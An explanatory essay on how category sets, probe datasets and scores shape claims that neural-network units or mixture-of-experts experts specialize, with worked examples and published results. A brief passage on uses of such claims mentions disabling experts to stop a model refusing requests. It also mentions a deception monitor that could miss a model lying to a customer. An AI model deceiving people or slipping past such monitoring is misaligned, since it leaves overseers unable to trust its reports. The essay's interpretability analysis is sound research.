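# How the choice of categories shapes findings of specialization in neural networks

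## What a claim of specialization consists of

Neural networks learn their behaviour from data, and their designers mostly don't assign jobs to the parts. But researchers keep finding parts in trained networks that seem to have a particular job, such as a neuron in an image classifier that responds to beds, or a group of sub-networks that a language model relies on for Arabic. They call such parts specialized. The search for them makes up much of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings.

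A typical finding of specialization is "this expert handles medical text", where an expert is one of many sub-networks inside certain language models. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives medical text as its first example of what an expert might specialize in. The finding depends on five choices by the analyst: the unit (which part of the network to look at), the category set (which list of subjects to sort text into), the probe dataset (which text to feed in), the score (how to turn the unit's activity into a number), and the baseline for chance (how large that number would be by luck). If the analyst changes one of these choices, the same expert, with the same weights, may no longer count as a medical expert.

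### Neurons, directions, experts and ablation

A neuron combines numbers from the layer before it using learned weights and outputs one number, its activation. A direction is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, so it also yields one number per input, and it can track something that no single neuron tracks. It is called a direction because the activations of 1,000 neurons are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the weights define a direction in that space. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count both neurons and directions as units, along with any other small part of a network that yields a single number and could have a meaning of its own.

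A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all the neurons of every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds many separate sub-networks, called experts, each containing many neurons, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. The router multiplies the token's activations by a matrix of learned weights to get one value per expert, converts these values into proportions that add up to one, and keeps the highest few. The layer then adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, each weighted by its proportion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses 4 for each token, and the open model OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 and uses 8. Training doesn't give the router subject labels such as "medicine", but it usually includes a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly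 across experts.

Ablation means switching a unit off to see what the network can no longer do. For a neuron, researchers usually fix the activation at zero. For an expert, there are two common methods, which test slightly different things. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, set the expert's output to zero, and no other expert takes its place. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, bar the router from picking the expert, so the token goes to the next expert in the ranking.

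### The five choices

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the usual way of naming a unit as one formula:

ĉ = arg max over c in C of sim(f, c; D)

Here f is the unit's activation, C the category set, D the probe dataset and sim the score. The analyst runs every input in D through the network, computes how well the labels for each category in C match the unit's activity, and names the unit after the highest-scoring category, ĉ. This procedure covers four of the five choices but omits the baseline. Without one, even a neuron with random weights would get a name, because any list of scores has a highest entry.

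An expert may not be the right choice for f. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code through six models. They scored every neuron inside every expert by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, and kept the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two separate samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random picks. The neurons for one kind of text cluster in certain experts, but those experts also contain neurons for other kinds, so counting tokens per expert can obscure a pattern that is clear in individual neurons.

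The same experiment shows that findings of specialization depend heavily on the choice of categories. The text included both multiple-choice questions and ordinary passages. With the subject held fixed, the overlap between the two formats averaged only 35%, compared with more than 60% within a format. An analyst who uses exam questions to find "medical" neurons will therefore partly find neurons for exam questions. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar dependence in image classifiers, whose neurons they divided into clusters. A single synthetic image could usually excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group of the same size, which suggests that the cluster's neurons share some visual feature. But removing a cluster almost never affected particular classes more selectively than removing a random group did.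 If they had used only class labels as categories, they would have found almost no evidence of specialization.

*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which examines keeping only 128 of a model's 256 experts, gives the starkest figures on the effect of the probe dataset. The 128 experts used most on code account for 81.3% of the routing on code, while the 128 used most on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, account for 38.0% of the routing on code. A random half of the experts would average 50%.

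Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the choice of score with an imaginary neuron for pets. The probe dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of active pictures that carry the label | Share of labelled pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap (both, divided by either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
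| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A very common way to check a label is to look only at the pictures that excite the neuron, but this cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and looking only at the pictures that carry the label cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog". Measuring the overlap between the two sets of pictures is the only way to identify "pet" as the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea to design two tests for 18 scores. One test deletes half of a correct label's marks at random, and the other adds marks that do not belong. A score passes a test if it drops after the change. Five of the 18 passed both.

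gpt-oss-20b sends each token to 4 of 32 experts, so the baseline is 12.5%, the share of medical tokens that an average expert receives. A share of 14% is only slightly higher and shows little specialization. Ablation also needs a baseline, because removing any experts may do harm. Salomone and colleagues studied Cohere's Command A+, which has 128 experts per layer. For each of six subjects or languages, they removed the 16 experts used most disproportionately for it and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of 16. They measured damage in nats, the unit of prediction loss. A rise of 0.69 nats means that the model gives the right next token half the probability it gave before. Random removals could raise the loss on Arabic by up to about 0.64 nats. Removing the 16 experts for general reasoning raised the loss on general questions by 0.10 nats, less than random removals could.

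### Preference, exclusivity and causal role

Even after all five choices are settled, saying that an expert "handles medical text" can mean three things. The expert may respond more to medical text than to other text (preference), it may respond to little else (exclusivity), or the model may need it to process medical text (causal role). People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, and an invented example shows why they shouldn't. Suppose a layer has eight experts, each token goes to one of them, and 100 of 1,000 test tokens come from medical text. With every expert in place, the model predicts 60 of those 100 correctly.

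| Expert | Medical tokens received | Other tokens received | Medical tokens predicted correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 150 | 52 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 45 |

Medical text makes up a quarter of expert A's tokens and a tenth of all tokens, so A's routing preference (the ratio of the two shares) is 2.5, even though three quarters of its tokens are not medical. Expert B receives only medical text, but the model does just as well without it because other experts can do the same work. Expert C has no preference for medical text, which makes up a tenth of its tokens, the same share as in the test data. Yet removing C does the most harm, perhaps because it processes words like "no" and "without" in every kind of text, and the later words of a clinical note depend on them.

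Real networks show the same gaps. Lasy and colleagues review recent reports of experts for a language, for code or for refusing harmful requests, and point out that each shows that an expert takes part in something, but not that it does nothing else. One expert in their own study responds to both "medical conditions" and "electronic components", so it would look like a medical expert if it were tested only on hospital records.

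Earlier work also found a gap between exclusivity and causal role. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) gave each neuron in several image classifiers a class selectivity index. The index is the difference between the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most and its mean activation for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. It is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that is active for only one. They then ablated the neurons and compared the damage with the index. On handwritten digits, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.095). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less.

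That result measures damage over all classes together, which can hide large losses in particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. An analyst who uses ablation therefore still has to choose which categories to score.

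Ablation can also miss work that a unit does. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that removing one unit may change little when other units carry the same information. Engmann and colleagues found such redundancy in OLMoE. In the layers they tested in the first two thirds of the model, removing seven of the eight experts chosen for a token raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, removing only two raised it by 0.155 nats. They also tested four statistics used to estimate which experts matter, such as how often the router picks an expert. Across three models, none reliably predicted which of a token's active experts would raise the loss more when removed.

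A unit may be necessary for a category and also for much else. Neuroscientists deal with this by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs function X but spares Y, while damage to region B does the reverse (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). Salomone and colleagues decided in advance that removing a group of experts should do no more than a third as much harm elsewhere as on its target. Removing the Arabic experts raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats and on any other language by at most 0.43. Of the six groups, only this one stayed within the limit once they allowed for statistical error. The code experts mattered for mathematics as well as code.

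### Missing inputs and bad labels

The analyst's choice of inputs and choice of labels can each mislead, as the pet neuron shows. If the cat is removed from the six pictures, "dog" matches the neuron's activity perfectly, with an overlap of 1, and nothing in the result suggests a mistake. New labels would not help, because the probe dataset lacks something the neuron responds to. If the cat is kept but "pet" is removed from the list of labels, "dog" is again the best match, with an overlap of 0.67. New pictures would not help in this case, because the problem is that the labels divide the inputs badly.

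More data of the same kind does not help with a missing label or a missing kind of input. Yan and colleagues prove a guarantee for the formula above. If the score is accuracy, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen label falls short of the best one by at most 2√(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2|D|)), where |C| is the number of categories and |D| the number of inputs. For 1,000 categories, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, that comes to about five percentage points. The guarantee limits the error from sampling noise, but it compares the chosen label only with others in C, and only on the source from which the analyst drew D, so it does not cover either problem.

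One practical worry is that a neuron in a chest X-ray model may be said to detect cloudy patches in the lung when it actually responds to the markings of a particular hospital. Both the dataset and the list of categories could easily contribute to this error. The dataset may hold few images of clear lungs with those markings, and a list of medical findings is unlikely to include hospital markings.

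### What people do with such claims

The most direct use is pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting parts. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a method for biomedicine that scores the experts on a sample of biomedical text, keeps a fixed fraction of them in each layer, and restricts the router to those. Pruning requires that the model can do without the deleted experts, which is a claim about causal role, but many of the scores in use measure preference. A pruned model that still works is also weak evidence for the score. Engmann and colleagues argue that in such redundant layers, nearly any way of choosing experts, even at random, will look harmless.

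Editing a model also relies on exclusivity. Someone who stops a model from refusing requests by switching off a few experts will want to know what else those experts were doing. The edit may also not last, because networks can compensate for changes to their parts, as He and colleagues note.

A unit used to monitor a model for deception has to be active whenever the model deceives and inactive otherwise, including in situations that nobody sampled in advance. It does not have to cause the deception. If researchers identified the unit using bluffs in a board game, it may stay inactive when the model lies to a customer, and the person monitoring it would wrongly conclude that the model was being honest.

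## One routing table scored under five sets of categories

An invented layer makes it possible to change the categories while everything else stays fixed. The text comes in eight kinds, all equally common: medicine, law, cooking and sport, each as prose and as tables. Each kind is a micro-domain, the term that Lasy and colleagues use for a fine category inside a broad one, such as "diseases" within medical text. The layer has four experts, the router picks one of them for each token, and its choice always follows the topic. For 8,000 tokens, the counts look like this:

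| Expert | Tokens from prose | Tokens from tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 medicine | 1,000 medicine |
| 2 | 1,000 law | 1,000 law |
| 3 | 1,000 cooking | 1,000 cooking |
| 4 | 1,000 sport | 1,000 sport |

Suppose five analysts receive these counts and each sorts the text differently. One uses the four topics, one the two formats, and one all eight micro-domains. The fourth uses two categories, medicine with law and cooking with sport. The fifth uses four mixed categories: medical prose with legal tables, legal prose with cooking tables, cooking prose with sport tables, and sport prose with medical tables.

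### Routing preference and mutual information

Medicine makes up all of expert 1's tokens and a quarter of all tokens, so expert 1's routing preference for medicine, the ratio of those two shares, is 4. Its preference for each of the other topics is 0. Prose makes up half of expert 1's tokens and half of all tokens, so the ratio for prose is 1, which means expert 1 has no preference for it.

Mutual information sums up the whole set of counts in one number, whereas a preference describes one expert and one category. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, explain it as the amount of information saved in communicating one labelling to someone who already knows another. Here the two labellings are the expert and the category. Someone who knows nothing about a token needs two yes/no questions, or 2 bits,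 to find out which of four equally busy experts received it. Someone who knows the token's topic needs no questions, which saves 2 bits, while someone who knows only its format still needs both and saves nothing.

The formula is

I = Σ p(e, c) · log₂ [ p(e, c) / (p(e) · p(c)) ]

where p(e, c) is the share of tokens that belong to category c and go to expert e, p(e) is the expert's share of all tokens, and p(c) is the category's. The fraction in the square brackets is the routing preference. Mutual information is therefore the logarithm of the preference, averaged over tokens. When the analyst sorts by topic, every token sits in a category for which its expert has a preference of 4, and log₂ 4 is 2.

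The five analysts get these results:

| Category set | Expert 1's preferences | Mutual information (bits) | Category entropy (bits) | Information ÷ category entropy | Information ÷ expert entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four topics | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two formats | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four mixed categories | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two pairs of topics | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
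| Eight micro-domains | 4 for two, 0 for six | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify a category, or an expert, with no other information. For k equally common categories, it is log₂ k.

The first analyst would report perfect specialization and the second would report none. Both results are correct for the categories used, because the experts divide the work by topic and ignore format. The second analyst would be wrong only to conclude that the experts aren't specialized at all.

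Preferences from different rows are hard to compare. A category that makes up half of all tokens can't have a preference above 2, because its share of an expert's tokens can't exceed 100%. Expert 1's preference of 2 for the medicine-and-law pair is therefore the maximum, while its preference of 2 for a mixed category is half the maximum. A high preference also doesn't show that every word in the category's name matters. Expert 1 has a preference of 4 for both medical tables and medical prose, so its preference for medical tables isn't due to the table format.

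The mixed categories score 0.5 after division by their entropy, which is the lowest possible score for any set that joins the eight micro-domains into four pairs, so it does not mean the network is halfway to specialization. Each pair contains text for at most two experts, so knowing the pair rules out at least two of the four and provides at least 1 bit of information. Of the 105 possible ways to form the pairs, sixty score exactly 1 bit, the average is 1.14 bits, and only the pairing by topic reaches 2 bits.

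### Merging categories and dividing by entropy

The other four sets in the table come from merging some of the eight micro-domains, and none scores more than the 2 bits of the full eight. Merging can never raise the score, by the data-processing inequality. If Z is computed from Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does (I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)). Here X is the expert, Y the micro-domain and Z the merged category. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof for this case. Anyone who knows Y can work out Z, so knowing Y is the same as knowing both. Discarding Y and keeping only Z therefore can't lower the uncertainty about X. Mutual information is the original uncertainty about X minus what remains, so merging can't increase it.

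Merging the two formats of each topic loses no information, because routing doesn't depend on format. It does depend on topic, so merging the four topics into two pairs loses 1 bit. If the finer categories are available for comparison, an analyst can use such losses to identify which distinctions routing depends on.

Raw mutual information has no fixed upper limit, so it's hard to judge whether 1 bit is a lot. Analysts therefore often divide it by an entropy to get a score from 0 to 1. The inequality can fail for this normalized score. Replacing eight micro-domains with two pairs of topics halves the information, from 2 bits to 1, but raises the normalized score from 0.67 to 1. The score rises because the divisor, the entropy of the categories, shrinks by a larger proportion, from 3 bits to 1.

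The last two columns of the table measure different things. Dividing by the entropy of the categories gives the fraction of the uncertainty about a token's category that is removed by knowing its expert. A token that went to expert 1 must have come from the medicine-and-law pair, so the pairs score 1. Dividing by the entropy of the experts gives the fraction of the uncertainty about a token's expert that is removed by knowing its category. A token from the medicine-and-law pair could have gone to expert 1 or expert 2, so the pairs score 0.5. Using the second column from the right to measure how specialized the experts are makes them look more specialized when the categories are broad.

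The most common normalization divides by the mean of the two entropies. Jerdee and colleagues object that this divisor changes with the labelling being tested, and they show that the division can reverse the ranking of two candidate labellings. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the fixed labelling, which in their case is a set of correct answers used to score many candidates. In this section's example, the routing is fixed and the category sets vary, so their advice implies using the last column, which always ranks category sets in the same order as the raw information does.

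That column has the opposite weakness, since splitting categories can never lower the score. If every token had its own category, any router would score 1. Jerdee and colleagues use the same extreme case, an algorithm that puts every object in its own group. The resulting labelling contains no information about the correct answer, but its ordinary mutual information is the highest possible.

### Two ways to get a good score by luck

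So far the counts have been exact. With a sample of real text, they would be uneven even if the router paid no attention to the categories, and mutual information would count the unevenness as a relationship. The errors don't cancel out, because the estimate can't fall below zero. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average inflation. Converted to bits, it is about

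(experts − 1) × (categories − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where N is the number of tokens. With 64 experts, one expert per token, and 10,000 tokens, it comes to 0.014 bits for 4 categories and 0.25 bits for 57, the number of subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. An analyst who switched from the short list to the long one would see the score rise by about 0.24 bits even if the experts ignored both.

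Inflation of this size matters most when the real relationship is weak. Bâ gives the example of a car insurer that sorts drivers into three age groups and claims into four levels. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Estimating it from a sample of 100 drivers adds about 0.03 nats, three times the true value.

The formula also assumes that each token is an independent draw. Tokens from the same document share a topic and usually much of their vocabulary, so 10,000 tokens from 50 documents provide far less evidence than 10,000 tokens from separate documents. The inflation could therefore be much larger than the formula gives.

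The formula stops giving meaningful results when categories are so fine that most hold a single input. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) groups inputs by which neurons they switch on, then measures how much information the group gives about the input's class. As the number of groups approaches the number of inputs, the estimate rises towards the full entropy of the classes, whether or not the network has learned anything about them, and the usual corrections don't fix this.

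To show how this can affect a comparison, Jerdee and colleagues generated networks with known communities and ran several algorithms to recover them. In many of the harder cases, the usual normalized score was higher for a setting of one algorithm that found far too many communities than for another setting that found somewhat too few. When the communities were so faint that most of the other scores indicated failure, the usual score still indicated that the first setting had found some.

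The second kind of luck comes from searching over many labels. The naming formula of Yan and colleagues takes the highest score over the whole category set, so adding a label, even an irrelevant one, can raise the winning score but never lower it. If the score is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, the scores of labels unrelated to a neuron follow a bell curve around 0 with a spread of about 1/√n for n inputs. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) uses this curve as its benchmark for chance correlations. With 1,000 inputs the spread is 0.032, so the expected highest correlation is about 0.05 among 10 irrelevant labels and about 0.10 among 1,000. A correlation of 0.10 would look convincing if an analyst had tested only that one label, because chance produces one so far from zero only about once in 600 tries.

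These figures assume that the labels are independent of each other. A list that contains "dog", "puppy" and "animal" behaves like a shorter one. Small samples, however, make the problem much worse. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulates the search with only 60 observations and finds that the expected top correlation is roughly 0.4 among 800 unrelated variables and almost 0.5 among 6,400. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) adds that, for a fixed sample, the top correlation can come close to 1 if the list is long enough.

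More labels don't inflate every score, though. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of neurons in models that read tables of data, uses mutual information to calculate how surprising each neuron's link to each concept is, then takes each concept's share of the neuron's total surprise. If neurons and concepts are unrelated, the probability that a given concept has a share of at least x is (1 − x)^(C − 1), where C is the number of concepts. A given concept will therefore have a share of at least a quarter 42% of the time with 4 concepts, but less than once in a trillion times with 100. Because the same score can be no evidence of specialization with a few categories and very strong evidence with many, it is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the number of categories. Analysts can correct for both kinds of luck, usually by shuffling the labels and scoring again.

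### Categories copied from the routing

Defining the categories by the routing itself guarantees a perfect score. If the first category is "tokens sent to expert 1", the second is "tokens sent to expert 2", and so on, each category matches exactly one expert. The mutual information is then as high as it can be, and every normalized version equals 1, even if the router picks experts at random.

Nobody would publish that category set, but an analyst can easily produce a milder version by accident. An analyst might read the tokens that expert 1 received, write a description that fits them, and then measure how well the description matches expert 1 on the same tokens. Part of the match is built in, because the description was written to fit those tokens. An analyst who tries twenty category sets on the same counts and reports the one with the highest score has the same problem.

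So a high score can't justify a category set, because categories copied from a network's own routing would always score highest.

### The ugly duckling theorem

A theorem that Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969 makes it harder to defend another possible argument for using the topics. The argument is that the topics are real categories and the mixed ones are artificial, because medical prose is similar to medical tables but not to legal tables.

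Similarity can be measured by counting the categories two things share. If any collection of micro-domains counts as a category, eight micro-domains form 2⁸ = 256 categories. A category that contains both medical prose and medical tables can include or leave out each of the other six, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such categories. Medical prose and legal tables also share 64, as does every other pair. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) states the general result that any two of n objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² categories. Watanabe named this the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's fairy tale, because by this measure a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

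In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling theorem and a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both words equally well. The date in its definition doesn't make "grue" more artificial than "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before that date and green otherwise) would need a date to define "green".

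The mixed categories work in the same way. One of them means "medicine if it's prose, law if it's a table", which sounds contrived, but an analyst who started from the mixed categories would have to define medicine as "the first category if it's prose, the fourth if it's a table". The formula for mutual information treats both sets of categories alike. If the four experts had divided the work by mixed category instead, the mixed categories would score 2 bits and the topics 1 bit, reversing the scores in the first and third rows of results.

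One response is to stop counting all 256 categories equally. Imafuku weights each category by the length of the computer programs that generate it, so that simpler categories count for more and some pairs of objects become more similar than others. This is a reasonable way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, because it rejects the premise of equal weights, but it still requires choosing a programming language. In a language with built-in words for the mixed categories, the topics would need longer programs than the mixed categories do. With only eight objects, the choice of language could easily decide which categories rank as simpler.

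The theorem concerns similarity when there is no reason to favour one category over another. An analyst nearly always has such a reason, so the theorem does not make all category sets equally good. Once the analyst has fixed the categories, the counts determine the scores, and renaming the categories would not change the 0 bits for format to 2. The theorem does rule out a score that needs no prior decision about which categories matter, and the analyst must justify that decision on grounds other than the score.

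One good reason to choose a set of categories is that it lets us predict where the network will send text that played no part in the choice. Suppose the network receives medical dialogue, a format that none of the five analysts had seen. We can predict from its topic that it will go to expert 1, but the mixed categories give us no prediction because they cover only prose and tables, and someone would have to extend them by hand.

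Another reason to choose one set of categories is what a person wants to do with the network. A hospital that wants a smaller model has reason to sort by topic, and the counts suggest keeping expert 1. A company that only processes tables has reason to sort by format. The score of 0 for format is also useful because it shows that every expert handles tables, so the counts provide no basis for deleting one expert rather than another.

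## Image neurons that change their label with the dataset

The routing in the invented layer followed topic by design, but in a real network researchers have to infer what a neuron responds to from labelled examples, and they rarely have a correct answer to check against. Researchers have labelled the same neurons in image classifiers using different photographs, vocabularies and scores, and their results show how much a neuron's label can depend on the examples.

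### How Network Dissection names a neuron

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automatic way to label neurons in convolutional layers. Each of these neurons applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its output for one image is a grid of numbers, called an activation map, that shows where the neuron responds.

The probe dataset and the category set both come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing sets of labelled pictures. It covers about 1,200 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure has four steps:

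1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the pixels that are either.

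The result is the overlap score from the pet example, counted in pixels across the whole dataset. A neuron counts as a detector if its overlap with some concept exceeds 0.04, and it is named after the concept it overlaps most. This cut-off is low, since marked and labelled areas of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

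They also ran a test that gives good reason to take the labels seriously. They applied random rotations to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. A network can compute the same answers from the rotated values, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The photographs, concepts and score were the same both times, so the original neurons must line up with these concepts far better than arbitrary directions do.

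That doesn't show whether a particular neuron has the right name. For neurons in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to, and even a neuron that consistently matches a concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept.

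### The same neurons on ADE20k and Pascal

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how far the labels depend on the photographs. They applied Network Dissection twice to one ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The first run used ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and the second used Pascal (10,103 pictures), both parts of Broden. They kept the network's weights, the score and the cut-off the same.

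Of the layer's 512 neurons, 123 passed the cut-off on both datasets. According to the main text, 60 of these received very different labels, but the appendix lists 69, so the share is either 49% or 56%. The count depends partly on how different two labels must be to qualify, since the appendix includes pairs such as "car" and "bus" or "water" and "boat". Both counts leave out neurons that passed on only one dataset and so had no label on the other.

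These are six of the neurons on the longer list:

| Neuron | Best label on ADE20k | Best label on Pascal | Overlap of the Pascal label on ADE20k | Overlap of the ADE20k label on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) | 0.011 | 0 |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) | 0 | 0.005 |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) | 0.018 | 0 |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) | 0 | 0.006 |
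| 172 | car (0.055) | bus (0.101) | 0 | 0.015 |
| 260 | flower (0.082) | food (0.069) | 0.033 | 0.064 |

Neurons 257 and 384 barely pass on ADE20k, so their labels there were already weak. Neuron 446 is harder to dismiss, because its overlap with "pool table" is more than three times the average best overlap that other researchers found in a network of this type.

The direction found for a concept also changed with the dataset. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one linear classifier on ADE20k and another on Pascal, using the network's activations to tell pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Each classifier's weights give a direction, called the concept activation vector. Given one picture with the concept and one without, the classifiers scored the first higher 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, on average. Yet the two directions for the same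 concept were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged less than 0.1.

The paper gives this average as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in a table. The 32 values in its appendix have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably gives the median. Either figure is only a little higher than chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions is typically about 0.04 above or below zero. The most similar pair was for "ceiling", at 0.267, and the pair for "rock" was at −0.024.

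It's not clear how much of this is due to the datasets. When neurons' activations are correlated, many different weightings can classify about equally well, so vectors learned from two halves of the same dataset might also differ. Comparing those vectors would provide a baseline. The result does show that a direction can classify a concept well without being *the* network's direction for it.

Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the network's answer from the concepts in a picture. The top concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

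### Base rates and the activation threshold

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the differences come from what the two datasets contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pictures of the same type of scene also differ. For example, Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Network Dissection is sensitive to such differences because it marks 0.5% of the pixels for every neuron, whatever the pictures show. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to dogs and somewhat less strongly to rugs, and that a dog fills a fifth of any picture it appears in. Dogs then cover 2.4% of Pascal's pixels, so all the marked pixels can be dog pixels, in which case "dog" scores 0.5/2.4, or 0.21. In ADE20k, dogs cover only 0.1% of the pixels. Even if the neuron marks all of them, the other 0.4% must fall on something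 else. If it falls on rugs, and rugs cover 1% of the dataset, "dog" scores 0.20 and "rug" scores 0.36. The neuron's label changes from "dog" to "rug", although it responds more strongly to dogs in both datasets.

The right base rates for a probe dataset depend on its purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to those the network was trained on. To measure similarity, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce its original answers on each probe dataset. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the answers on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the training data. This makes ADE20k the better choice for describing what the network does with ordinary scene photographs, though someone who plans to use the network on animal pictures would have good reason to choose Pascal.

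### Neurons with two meanings

A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, could get a different label from each dataset. For example, a neuron that responded to both pool tables and horses would be named for pool tables on pictures of rooms and for horses on pictures of animals. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that polysemanticity explains most of the label changes. They scored both labels of all 69 neurons on both datasets, and only seven neurons, including neuron 260 ("flower" and "food"), had both labels score above 0.04 on the same dataset.

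This check is weaker than it looks. For more than half of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label has an overlap of zero on ADE20k, to three decimal places. Many of these labels have different names in ADE20k, such as "autobus" for "bus", "plane" for "airplane" and "railroad train" for "train". The zeros probably mean only that no pixel in ADE20k has the Pascal label. The experiment therefore changed the category set as well as the photographs.

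Rare concepts cause a similar problem. If horses covered 0.01% of a dataset's pixels, no neuron could score above 0.02 for "horse", even one that marked every horse. So a low score for the second label doesn't rule out a second meaning, and quite a few of these neurons may be polysemantic. A better test would be to show each neuron equal numbers of pool tables and horses and compare its activations directly.

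### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

Some neurons may have a single meaning that the dataset has no label for. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to describe such neurons by joining Broden's labels into logical formulas. They studied another ResNet18 trained on scenes, using ADE20k's pictures and 1,105 concepts. Their search starts with the single labels, adds another label to each of the best ten using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the best ten results, and repeats. A formula of length one is the Network Dissection label.

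Network Dissection names neuron 106 "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The overlap rises to 0.12 with a formula of length three and to 0.17 with one of length ten. The longest formula includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields. The neuron responds to sports fields in general, so "bullring" was a poor name for it.

Across the layer, the mean overlap rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of length ten, which still leaves most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Some increase was inevitable, because the search over longer formulas also includes all the shorter ones and there are more than 10³⁰ ways to fill ten places from 1,105 concepts. Scoring the chosen formulas on new pictures would show how much of the gain is real.

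Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. One neuron, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seemed from the pictures to respond to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. An analyst who read only the formula would have seen three unrelated things and called the neuron polysemantic, so the number of neurons counted as polysemantic also depends on the vocabulary.

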